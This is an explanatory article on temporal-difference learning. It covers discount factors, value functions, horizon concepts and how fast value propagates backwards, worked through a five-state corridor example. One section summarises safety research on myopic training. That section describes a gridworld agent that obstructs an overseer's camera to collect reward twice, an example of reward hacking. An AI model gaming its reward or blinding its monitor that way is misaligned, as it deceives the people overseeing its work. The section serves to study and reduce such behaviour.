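# Temporal-difference bootstrapping and the long-range value it brings to short-horizon learners

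## Returns, discounting and learning from one's own estimates

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods for predicting future reward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent, or learner) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards that follow. A TD method corrects each prediction against the next one, before the outcome is known, whereas most ways of learning to predict wait for the outcome. This is called bootstrapping, which means building the target for one estimate partly from other current estimates. Because each estimate depends on the next, a reward many steps away can change an estimate whose own update covers a single step. This matters for AI safety as well as for theory, because it raises the question of whether giving a learner a short-horizon objective keeps long-range value out of it.

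### Rewards, returns and the discount factor

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to the next state. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, which may involve chance. The standard theory also assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next.

The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow, each weighted by how far off it is:

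G = r₁ + gamma × r₂ + gamma² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, and gamma, the discount factor, is the number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step of delay. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists treat this quantity as a fact about a person's preferences, whereas in reinforcement learning the engineer often chooses it. Discounting is also mathematically convenient, because a gamma below 1 keeps the sum finite even when the rewards never stop.

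A common rule of thumb is that a learner looks about 1/(1 − gamma) steps ahead, which is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + gamma + gamma² and so on. This gives 100 steps for gamma = 0.99, ten for 0.9, two for 0.5 and one for 0. Rewards beyond that distance still count if gamma is above 0. With gamma = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight falls on rewards more than ten steps away.

Suppose an agent moves through a corridor of five states, s1 to s5. In each state it can exit, which gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode, or continue. Continuing from any of the first four states gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to the next state. Continuing from s5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that starts at s1 and always continues therefore receives 0 on each of its first four moves and 1 on its fifth.

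### Value functions

A value function gives the expected return from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, Q(s, a). Both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards. The optimal value function assumes the best possible behaviour, and it satisfies an equation that goes back to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s:

V(s) = the largest, over the available actions, of the expected value of r + gamma × V(s′)

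where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. The value of a state is thus the reward for one step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. (For a fixed policy the same equation holds with an average over the policy's actions in place of the maximum.) The equation turns a problem about whole futures into many problems about single steps, and all of TD learning rests on it.

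Someone who knows the corridor can solve it by starting at the far end. At s5, continuing gives a reward of 1 and exiting gives 0.3, so V(s5) = 1 for any gamma. With gamma = 0.9, continuing from s4 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.3 from exiting, so V(s4) = 0.9. The same calculation works for each earlier state, back to s1. The results for three discount factors follow.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
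|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gamma = 0.9 | 0.656, continue | 0.729, continue | 0.81, continue | 0.9, continue | 1, continue |
| gamma = 0.5 | 0.3, exit | 0.3, exit | 0.3, exit | 0.5, continue | 1, continue |
| gamma = 0 | 0.3, exit | 0.3, exit | 0.3, exit | 0.3, exit | 1, continue |

With gamma = 0.5, s3 is the last state where leaving is better, because continuing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and leaving is worth 0.3. At s1 and s2, continuing leads to a state worth 0.3, which discounting reduces to 0.15, so an agent that starts at s1 leaves at once. The whole walk from s1 is worthwhile only if gamma exceeds about 0.74, the point at which gamma⁴ equals 0.3.

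Although the bottom two rows look alike, a larger distant reward could change the agent's choice only when gamma = 0.5. The distant reward is then small but still part of the calculation. If continuing from s5 paid 5 instead of 1, the best policy at s1 would be to walk the whole corridor. When gamma = 0, continuing from s1 is worth exactly 0, whatever the reward at the end. A learner like this, which training pushes to maximise only immediate reward, is called a myopic learner.

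### Learning from outcomes and learning from estimates

Working backwards requires a map of the corridor. A learner without one has to estimate values from experience, and the plainest way is to wait and see. The Monte Carlo method plays an episode to its end, adds up the return G that actually followed each state, and moves the estimate for that state part of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + alpha × [G − V(s)]

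Alpha is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. This method works, and its target is right on average, but Rawat lists two drawbacks. The learner cannot update anything until the episode is over, which rules out tasks that never end. The return also varies a lot between episodes because it includes the effects of every chance event along the way.

One-step TD learning replaces the full return with one real reward and an estimate of the rest:

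V(s) ← V(s) + alpha × [r + gamma × V(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error: immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state, minus the estimate of the present state. Suppose that gamma is 0.9, and that the learner in the corridor has already found out that s5 is worth 1 but still has s4 down as 0. It continues from s4 to s5 and receives nothing. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the TD error is 0.9, and with alpha = 0.5 the estimate for s4 rises to 0.45. No reward arrived on that step. The estimate rose entirely on the strength of another estimate, and a later visit to s3 can pass the news further back. (A target may also include several real rewards before an estimate takes over.)

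The general theory of such methods dates from Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), but the idea is older. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, and Sutton had used a similar scheme in earlier work. Each time, the method was one part of a larger system that nobody fully understood. In 1988 Sutton studied the prediction method on its own, named it and proved that it converges in some special cases.

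In Sutton's first example, a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday a 75% chance. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's forecasts at once, whereas a TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast.

Sutton uses a board game to show how an estimate can be a better learning target than the actual outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In a later game, a new position leads straight into this bad one, but the player wins anyway. Learning from the outcome, the player would mark the new position as winning because of a single lucky game. A TD update would mark the new position as bad, using the estimate for the known position and therefore drawing on all the earlier games.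 The argument relies on the assumption about states made above. If arriving through the new position improved the player's chances in the old one, the TD update would not account for this.

A drawback of bootstrapping is that the estimate inside the target may be wrong, as most are early in training, and the learner then copies the error backwards along with the information. Rawat describes a tradeoff between variance and bias, in which a TD target varies less than a full return but is biased towards the learner's current estimates, and the bias shrinks as those estimates improve. In Sutton's test on a random walk over five states, one-step TD learning needed less data than Monte Carlo to reach good predictions.

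Sutton also pointed out that TD learning and ordinary learning from outcomes are the same in single-step problems, where the correctness of each prediction is revealed all at once. Setting gamma to 0 turns any task into such a problem. The term gamma × V(s′) vanishes and the TD error becomes r − V(s), which leaves, as Rawat notes, the rule that the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 for conditioning in animals. A learner with gamma = 0 does not bootstrap, so its value estimates for later states in the corridor cannot affect its updates for earlier ones.

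### From predicting to choosing

State values alone do not tell an agent what to do unless it also knows where each action leads. Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, gets round this by learning the values of actions directly:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + alpha × [r + gamma × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The target is calculated as if the agent will act optimally from there on, whatever it actually does next, so a Q-learner can learn about the best policy even while it behaves at random. SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, differs only in replacing the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the quantities used in the update.

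The difference appears whenever the agent explores, that is, tries actions it does not currently rate highest. Suppose the agent in the corridor, with gamma = 0.9, has learned the values at s5 correctly but exits there one time in twenty to explore. Q-learning still values continuing from s4 at 0.9. SARSA's estimate averages about 0.87 because it includes the occasional wasted exit. Rawat gives the standard example of a grid with a cliff along one edge. Q-learning learns the short route beside the drop, and the agent sometimes falls off while exploring. SARSA learns a longer, safer route because its values take those falls into account. Long-range value always depends on an assumption about later behaviour, and the two methods make different assumptions.

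Many systems split the work between an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which picks actions. The critic is a learned value function that trains the actor or helps to choose its actions. Commonly, the critic learns by TD updates, and the same TD error then adjusts the actor. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely. With gamma = 0.9 and an accurate critic, an agent that exits at s4 gets 0.3 where the critic's estimate was 0.9. The TD error is −0.6, so the actor becomes less likely to exit there. The actor can learn from this one-step error without receiving the reward at the end of the corridor, because the critic's estimates already account for later rewards.

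In the corridor, a learner can keep its estimates in a table with one entry per state or action. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, now usually a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers, or parameters, than there are states. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which reached expert level at backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself, estimated the chance of winning from any position using a network with only 80 hidden units and about 16,000 parameters. Such a network can estimate the value of positions it has never seen, which is called generalisation. But because states no longer have separate entries, an update meant for one state also changes the estimates for many others, including states that were never updated directly.

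### Why some safety researchers want myopic learners

Some safety researchers see a use for short-sightedness, which most engineers regard as a defect. They think it could limit reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a myopic agent has no incentive to carry out long-term plans, or to accept less reward now for more later, and so might be less prone to misbehaviour that earns reward only after several steps.

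*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a training method. In one of its test environments, a small grid world, the agent earns reward for moving a block to a goal while a camera watches. The hack is to obstruct the camera first and then score twice. Obstructing the camera helps only by making more reward possible later, so an agent with gamma = 0 gains nothing from it. In the experiments, the ordinary learner found the hack and the myopic one did not, although the myopic learner had some help from a score the method adds for each action, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be.

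Myopic training reduces performance. Leike and colleagues note that it leaves the human to work out which actions lead to good long-run results, which limits what the agent can discover for itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also lists reduced performance as a drawback, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend their method for today's systems. Myopia also doesn't prevent hacks that are rewarded immediately, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) stresses. If the 0.3 for leaving the corridor were a scoring mistake, the myopic agent would exploit it more readily than a far-sighted one.

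The argument also has a gap, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Myopic training removes an incentive, but it does not guarantee that the agent will behave as if the future did not exist. In the corridor, a learner with gamma = 0 values continuing from s1 at 0 and exits. That result assumes that the learner starts with no estimates of its own, shares no parameters with a longer-sighted one, and trains only on the corridor's own rewards. An engineer might instead start with a critic from earlier training at gamma = 0.9, which already values s1 at 0.656. One network might learn values for several discount factors at once. Or an overseer who knows about the reward of 1 at the far end might reward the agent at s1 for continuing.

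## Four meanings of "horizon" in a learning agent

Researchers use "horizon" in at least two senses, so a "short-horizon" learner could be one that gives distant rewards little weight or one that takes in only a few real rewards at each update. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) says that the discount factor specifies an agent's "prediction horizon", whereas *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses "TD horizon" for the number of steps that each update spans. These two numbers don't determine what the agent's estimates contain or how far ahead its behaviour leads to reward, so a full description needs four quantities.

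### Definitions

The objective horizon is how far ahead rewards count in the quantity the learner tries to maximise. Gamma usually sets this horizon, which has no sharp end unless gamma is 0. An engineer can also impose a hard cutoff, as Farquhar and colleagues do in a variant of their method that counts rewards from only the next few steps. They define a step as ending at a reward, or at a response from the environment that the agent could take into account. For a chatbot, a step might be a whole turn of dialogue, so an objective horizon of one step can cover a long piece of text.

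Backup depth is the number of real rewards in a target before an estimate replaces the rest. It is 1 for one-step TD learning, while a Monte Carlo target contains every reward up to the end of the episode.

The information horizon is the distance to the furthest consequences that a learned estimate actually reflects. No setting fixes it directly, and it can change during training. One way to measure it is to change a reward some number of steps away, keep everything nearer the same, train the learner further, and check whether the estimate changes.

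The reach of the behaviour is the delay between an action and the most distant reward it helps to secure, regardless of why the agent chose that action. An agent that exits the corridor at s1 gets a reward on the same move, while one that continues to the end gets a reward on the fifth move.

Changing the objective horizon can change behaviour, though not always in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two tasks in which the agent picks a branch at a fork. In one, the best choice switches from left to right as gamma rises past 0.5. In the other, left is best when gamma is very small or very large, and right is best in between. This can happen when one branch gives a small reward immediately and a large one much later, while the other gives a moderate reward at some point between the two.

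Backup depth, by contrast, need not change the learner's objective. Park and colleagues use a task modelled on a combination lock, with states arranged in a row. Each state has one correct action, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. They compare a learner that uses one real reward per target with one that uses 64. If the data cover the task fully, both have the same optimal Q function.

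### How they come apart in the corridor

The table describes four learners when the agent is at s1.

| Learner | Objective horizon | Backup depth | Information horizon | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning, gamma = 0.99, early in training | about 100 steps | 1 | 1 step | exits for 0.3 |
| One-step Q-learning, gamma = 0.99, fully trained | about 100 steps | 1 | 5 steps | walks to the reward of 1 |
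| Monte Carlo, gamma = 0 | 1 step | whole episode | 1 step | exits for 0.3 |
| Actor with a fully trained one-step critic, gamma = 0.9 | about 10 steps | 1 | 5 steps | walks to the reward of 1 |

Each Q-learning update uses only one real reward, but the trained estimate for continuing from s1 is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, all from the reward on the fifth move. Early in training, updates have not yet carried that reward's value back to s2. The estimate for continuing is still 0, so the agent exits, even though its objective already gives future rewards the same weight as it will after training.

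The Monte Carlo learner has the opposite problem. It can play an episode to the end and record the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, but with gamma = 0 it multiplies all but the first by zero, so the return from s1 is 0. Long trajectories in the training data are therefore no evidence that a learner uses distant rewards.

The actor learns to walk the whole corridor because its long-range critic scores continuing from s1 above exiting. It can still look myopic, since each update concerns one action in one state. Farquhar and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an overseer plays out the full trajectory and then scores each action with the same calculations as ordinary reinforcement learning. Myopic training on those scores is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

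The information horizon can also stay short after training. With gamma = 0.5, exiting is the better choice at s3, so the value of s3 depends only on the exit, and information about the final reward goes no further back. Raising that reward from 1 to 1.1 would not change any estimate at s1. The increase would affect estimates before s3 only if it were large enough to make continuing the better choice at s3.

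In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on which situation comes next. Choosing an advertisement for each new visitor to a website is roughly like this. A myopic learner loses no reward by ignoring the future here. If an engineer used gamma = 0.99, the estimates would include many steps of future reward, but this added amount would be the same for every action, so the agent would make the same choices.

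Systems that plan also have a planning horizon, the number of steps they simulate before choosing an action. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a controller that plans a short way ahead in a learned model of its environment and uses a learned value function to account for everything beyond. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), this controller planned only three steps ahead. The paper also tested planning in the same model without the value function, on two tasks that involve swinging up a pendulum or pole. Plans of up to ten steps gave near-random results, and success took plans of 20 to 50 steps. The comparison is imperfect because the planner without the value function scored its plans by their distance from a goal state instead of by predicted reward. Still, it suggests how much planning ahead a learned value function can replace.

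### Why gamma = 0 closes the bootstrap route

A learner with gamma = 0 does not bootstrap, because gamma multiplies V(s′) in the one-step target, r + gamma × V(s′). Adding more real rewards to the target does not change this. The extra rewards have weights gamma, gamma² and so on, and the value estimate that follows n real rewards has weight gammaⁿ, so all of these weights are zero when gamma = 0. This is true however accurate the value function is and however long training lasts.

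This argument is only about bootstrapping. It does not cover anything that the reward r already reflects, or what the estimate for the present state contained when training began. (In a table, repeated updates would eventually replace that old content with the immediate reward.)

With a small positive gamma, bootstrapping still passes back distant value, but less of it. At gamma = 0.1, the target for continuing from s1 is a tenth of V(s2), whatever rewards V(s2) reflects. If the learner trained V(s2) at the same gamma, V(s2) is 0.3, from exiting at s2, and the target is 0.03. If V(s2) came from a critic trained at gamma = 0.9, it is 0.729 and the target is about 0.073, all of it from the reward at the far end of the corridor. With a gamma of 0.1 throughout, that reward would have a weight of only 0.0001 at s1. Discounting shrinks distant rewards this much only when every estimate along the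 way uses the same small gamma.

### Fixed-horizon TD

Setting gamma to 0 shuts out even the second step. De Asis and colleagues studied a method that lets through a chosen number of steps and nothing beyond them. The learner keeps a separate value function for each horizon h, from 1 up to some maximum H. Each one predicts the total reward over the next h steps (discounted, if the engineer wishes), and the update is:

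V(s, h) ← V(s, h) + alpha × [r + gamma × V(s′, h − 1) − V(s, h)]

V(s, 0) is fixed at 0, so the one-step estimate learns from immediate rewards alone, the two-step estimate learns from a reward plus the one-step estimate, and so on. Each bootstrap uses up one step of the horizon, which limits how far back information about a reward can spread. In ordinary TD learning, a value function bootstraps from itself, so that information can keep spreading to earlier states for as long as training continues.

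Suppose a learner in the corridor has gamma = 0.9 and picks the best action for each horizon. From s3, the three-step value is 0.81, because the final reward comes on the third move. From s1, the five-step value is 0.656, but the four-step value is only 0.3 and would stay 0.3 however large the final reward was. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) expresses this limit with a matrix that passes values from each horizon to the next. The matrix's Hth power is exactly zero, whereas powers of a gamma between 0 and 1 only approach zero.

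The method can still approximate ordinary discounted values. De Asis and colleagues show that if no reward is larger than R in size, the h-step value differs from the ordinary one by at most gammaʰ × R/(1 − gamma). With gamma = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the difference at 50 steps is at most about 0.05. The method requires extra computation because one-step updates need a value function for every horizon up to H.

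They aimed for stable learning, not safety. No value function bootstraps from itself, so an error cannot feed back into its own target. They also found that a short horizon can help an agent act well. In a maze where random moves replaced 75% of the agent's choices, a 16-step horizon worked considerably better than longer ones, even though an optimal policy takes about 62 steps on average to get out. An 8-step horizon did poorly.

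The horizon strictly limits the training targets, but information from beyond it may still influence a value function in other ways. In one experiment, on a simulated lunar lander, the value functions for all horizons shared one network's hidden layers, so training on the longest horizon could shape the features that the shortest one used.

Farquhar and colleagues note that, under their version, rewards past the cutoff affect what the agent does later, which in turn affects the rewards inside the present window. Suppose the agent in the corridor always counts the next three moves, with gamma = 0.9. At s3 the final reward is within range, so the agent continues, and continuing from s2 therefore brings no reward within three moves. Without the final reward, the agent would exit at s3, and continuing from s2 would be worth 0.27. The final reward thus changes the three-move value at s2, even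 though it is four moves away. Farquhar and colleagues expect such effects to be milder than those of ordinary long-horizon training. Fixed-horizon Q-learning avoids this effect because its estimate for each horizon assumes the best actions for that horizon alone.

### Representing long-range value and acting on it

A network can estimate distant reward accurately without those estimates influencing any action. In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict rewards in Atari games under many different discount factors. The network learned from saved records of games played by a separate, previously trained agent, so its predictions could not have affected any of the moves.

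A researcher can test whether a learner represents long-range value by changing only a distant reward and checking whether the learner's estimates change after more training. Language models often have no explicit value estimate to check, so researchers can instead train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict something from the network's internal activity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. Before the model began its answer, a probe using under 1% of the neurons in a layer could predict this with moderate accuracy. This result shows that the neurons carried the information, but it is not by itself evidence that the model used it.

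Showing that an agent acts on long-range value requires changing its value estimate and observing what it does. Suppose someone overwrites V(s2) with 0 in the corridor and changes nothing else. An agent that chooses by comparing r + gamma × V(s′) for each action will now exit at s1, but one that continues for another reason, perhaps because an overseer rewarded it directly for continuing, will keep walking.

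Xu and colleagues tried something similar by setting the activity of the most predictive 1% of neurons to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, while silencing random neurons barely affected it. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because these neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show what the neurons were doing. The evidence would be stronger if raising or lowering the predicted value of one line of reasoning made the model more or less likely to pursue it.

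Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the behaviour and internal activity of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, in a game with two choices per round. The first choice earned nothing and led to one of two states, where the second choice earned a reward. A learner with gamma = 0 has no reason to prefer either first move. Q-learning fitted the model's choices better than a version with gamma = 0 did. The researchers also found an internal feature that tracked TD errors with a correlation of 0.58. Switching it off made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner, while switching off a feature with little relation to TD errors did not make its play less like Q-learning. The reward came only one move after the first choice, so the result covers a very short stretch of future.

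An agent's behaviour can mislead us about whether its value estimates include the final reward. The agent that an overseer rewards for each step walks the whole corridor without estimating the final reward. With gamma = 0.5, an agent at s3 exits, even though its estimate of 0.25 for continuing comes entirely from the final reward. It would stay if that estimate were above 0.3.

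## How fast value moves backwards under one-step updates

The time one-step updates take to carry the value of the final reward back to s1 depends on the step size, the order of the updates and how random the environment is. In some published results this time grows exponentially with the delay, while in the corridor the number of passes can grow linearly. The difference comes mostly from the step sizes.

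### The corridor, pass by pass

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, gamma is 1, and the agent always continues. The true value of every state is then 1. The learner updates each state as the agent leaves it.

On the first pass, the update at s1 uses the estimate for s2, which is 0, so nothing changes. The same happens at s2, s3 and s4. At s5 the agent receives the reward, and with alpha = 0.5 the estimate there rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the estimate for s4 rises to 0.25 and the one for s5 to 0.75. On the third pass, s3 gets its first non-zero estimate, 0.125. Value moves back only one state per pass because the learner updates each state before the one that follows it. The estimate for s1 first rises above 0 on the fifth pass, to about 0.03.

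There is an exact formula for these estimates. Write V(d, k) for the estimate, after k passes, of the state d steps before s5, so that d is 0 for s5 and 4 for s1. The update rule is then:

V(d, k) = (1 − alpha) × V(d, k − 1) + alpha × V(d − 1, k − 1)

For s5 the final reward takes the place of the next state's estimate, so V(−1, k) is always 1. The solution is the probability of getting at least d + 1 successes in k independent tries, each with a chance alpha of success. In symbols:

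V(d, k) = P(Binomial(k, alpha) ≥ d + 1)

We can check this by looking at the last of the k tries. If it fails, which has probability 1 − alpha, the earlier k − 1 tries must contain at least d + 1 successes, and if it succeeds, which has probability alpha, they need only d. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives the update rule. The starting values also match, since zero tries can't produce a success, and the probability of at least zero successes is always 1, which is the value of V(−1, k).

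With alpha = 0.1, the estimates grow as follows.

| Passes | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.264 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.133 | 0.323 | 0.608 | 0.878 |
| 47 | 0.512 | 0.704 | 0.862 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The estimate for s5 exceeds half its true value on pass 7, s4 on pass 17, s3 on pass 27, s2 on pass 37 and s1 on pass 47. Each extra state adds 1/alpha passes, which is ten here. In a corridor of 100 states, the first state would need about 1,000 passes to reach half its true value. The number of passes grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. Because each pass contains one update per state, the total number of updates grows with the square of the length.

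The information horizon at s1 reaches five steps on the fifth pass, but the estimate there is only 0.00001, far too small to affect a choice. If the agent compared its estimate for continuing with the 0.3 for exiting, it would exit at s1 after 36 passes but continue after 37.

Discounting doesn't change this timing. With gamma = 0.9, the true value of s1 is 0.656, and after each pass the estimate is the same fraction of 0.656 as the table's estimate is of 1. If the corridor had random events, the estimates would vary from one training run to another. *Analytical MSE Curves for TD Learning* derives exact learning curves for two small chains of states with random events, splitting the average squared error into bias and variance. The corridor has no random events, so all of its error is bias.

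### Where exponential costs come from

The formula extends to step sizes that change during training. The chance of success on each pass is then the step size for that pass, and the average number of successes is the sum of the step sizes so far. Value therefore moves back about one state each time this sum grows by 1. With a constant alpha, the sum after k passes is alpha × k, which gives the steady pace above.

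A natural alternative is a step size of 1/k on pass k, which makes each estimate the average of all its targets so far. In the corridor, s5 is then correct after one pass, and s4 reaches half its true value on pass 2, s3 on pass 7, s2 on pass 21 and s1 on pass 57. The sum of the step sizes grows only like the logarithm of k, so each further state multiplies the number of passes by about 2.7. A state nine steps before the last would need roughly 8,700 passes, against 97 with a constant alpha of 0.1. The average gives the early targets, which were 0 only because value had not yet reached the next state, the same weight as the later and better ones.

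In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved general bounds on the time Q-learning needs. With a step size of 1/k, their bound grows exponentially in the rule-of-thumb horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), and they give a simple example that does take exponential time. With a step size of 1/k^omega, where omega is between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only as a power of the horizon. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvári (1997) had already found that the error can shrink as slowly as 1/k^(R(1 − gamma)), where R is the frequency of the least visited state-action pair divided by that of the most visited. Even if every pair were visited equally often, the error at gamma = 0.99 would fall like 1/k^0.01.

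A single state is enough to show the effect. Suppose its only action leads back to itself with a reward of 0, and its estimate starts at 1 instead of the true value of 0. Each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − (step size) × (1 − gamma). The number of updates needed to halve the error is roughly:

| Step size on update k | gamma = 0.9 | gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 500 | 10³⁰ |
| 1/k^0.8 | 60 | 700,000 |
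| 0.1 throughout | 69 | 693 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − gamma)k) | 10 | 100 |

The last row is the "rescaled" step size that Wainwright (2019) analyses in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*. It stays large for about 1/(1 − gamma) updates, then also falls in proportion to 1/k. For a fixed permitted error, the worst-case bound on the number of rounds of updates is proportional to 1/(1 − gamma)⁵. Step sizes of 1/k^omega also give a bound that grows as a power of the horizon, and the best omega for long horizons is 0.8.

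For these bounds, Wainwright assumes a table of estimates and a simulator that supplies an independent sample for every state and action in every round. The learner updates the whole table at once, so unlike a learner walking a corridor, it never has to find its way to a reward. The bounds require many rounds largely because the next state is random, so the learner must average over many samples. In simulations on a five-state problem with random transitions, Wainwright found that the number of rounds grew with about the fourth power of the horizon.

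Li, Cai and colleagues later proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) that the data Q-learning needs in the worst case grows with the fourth power of the horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), and that the third power is enough when there is only one action and the learner only predicts values. Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply Q-learning's worst-case data requirement by about 10,000, partly because values can be ten times larger at the longer horizon while the permitted error stays the same.

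Their result fits the corridor's rule of 1/alpha passes per state. For a permitted error of epsilon, one constant step size they analyse is proportional to (1 − gamma)³ × epsilon², which is tiny when the horizon is long. A learner needs such small steps to average out chance events, but they make value move backwards slowly. Multiplying 1/alpha by a distance of 1/(1 − gamma) gives 1/((1 − gamma)⁴ × epsilon²), with the same fourth power as their bound.

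The rescaled step size depends only on gamma, which the engineer knows, but choosing a step size is harder when a formula with fewer parameters replaces the table. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out that many analyses of TD learning with linear formulas require quantities that are difficult to estimate, such as how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. They use a step size that shrinks exponentially on a fixed schedule, so that it doesn't need to be tuned to these quantities.

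*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes a different exponential claim, that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the number of steps between an action and its reward. Its theorem assumes that estimates start at 0, the reward comes only at the end of the episode and the step size is below 1. Under these assumptions, an action i steps before the last one gets its first non-zero update no sooner than i episodes after the first episode, and that update is alpha^(i+1) times the reward. The paper's own method moves the reward to the earlier actions that caused it.

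The theorem proves that the first update is exponentially small, and the corridor results match this exactly. With alpha = 0.1, the first non-zero estimate at s1 is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The claim that the learner therefore needs exponentially many updates goes beyond the theorem and doesn't follow from a tiny first update. Later updates are larger because the estimate for s2 has grown in the meantime. The gain per pass at s1 peaks at about 0.02 on passes 40 and 41, about 2,000 times the first gain.

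Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider agents whose routes vary because of chance or exploration, and explicitly exclude an agent that always takes the same route with a fixed step size. An agent whose route varies can need exponentially many episodes for another reason. If it tosses a fair coin at each state to decide whether to exit, it collects the final reward in only one episode out of 32. With 20 states, the figure would be about one in a million. A Monte Carlo learner following the same policy would reach the reward just as rarely, so this slowdown comes from exploration rather than bootstrapping.

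### Updating in a better order

On the learner's first pass through the corridor, four of the five updates change nothing, because each happens before the next state's value reflects the reward. If the learner instead waited until the end of the pass and updated s5 first, then s4 and so on, the reward could reach s1 in a single pass, even though each target would still contain only one real reward.

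Updating the states in backward order saves four passes, one for each state between the reward and s1, whether alpha is 1 or 0.1. With alpha = 1, s1 gets its full value in one pass instead of five. With alpha = 0.1, it reaches half its value on pass 43 instead of pass 47. The saving matters less at small step sizes because most of the delay comes from building up each estimate.

*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) sets the learning rate, alpha, to 1 when updating a table from a single episode. Its example has four states in a row, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last. The learner has stored one episode, in which the agent moved through states 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. Working backwards through these five moves, the learner finds the best path after five updates.

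Lee and colleagues compare this with experience replay, in which a learner stores past moves and draws from them at random for its updates. The draws must include the move into state 4, later a move from 2 to 3, and later still the move from 1 to 2. This takes 12.5 draws on average, but they report that the learner needs more than 40 to find the best path with near certainty.

A step size of 1 is risky when outcomes vary. Suppose the reward at the end of the corridor is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. After each backward pass, every estimate would equal the latest reward rather than the true average of 0.5. Neural networks add another difficulty because they often give neighbouring states similar estimates. An overestimate at one state can then enter the target for the state before it, and repeatedly taking the maximum over actions makes the error grow.

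To limit this, Lee and colleagues mix each value passed back from the later state with the network's existing estimate, in a proportion set by the diffusion factor. At 1 the learner relies fully on the backward values, and at 0 it uses ordinary one-step targets. They prove that the tabular version converges to the optimal values in deterministic environments, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. In stochastic environments, the proof also requires a small enough diffusion factor.

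The order of updates made a large difference in the experiments. Agents trained in 10-by-10 mazes where walls filled half the positions on average. After 100,000 steps, the backward learner's median path was 2.3 times the shortest possible length, compared with 16.6 times for a one-step learner that updated on randomly drawn moves. A learner whose targets included many real rewards reached 3.1 times, and did slightly better than the backward learner in the mazes with the fewest walls. On 49 Atari games, the backward method matched the average score of DQN, a Q-learner with a neural network, using 5% of the game frames.

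Prioritised sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson introduced in 1993, chooses the order of updates without following any one episode. The learner keeps a record of which states lead to which others. Whenever an estimate changes, the learner works out how much the estimates for the states leading there would change, queues those states with the largest change first, and updates from the front of the queue. In the corridor with alpha = 1, a change at s5 puts s4 at the front, then s3, s2 and s1, so four more updates carry the value back to s1 without another walk. The method is most useful when a state has many possible predecessors, including ones that the latest episode did not visit. If the record is wrong, the updates would send value back to the wrong states.

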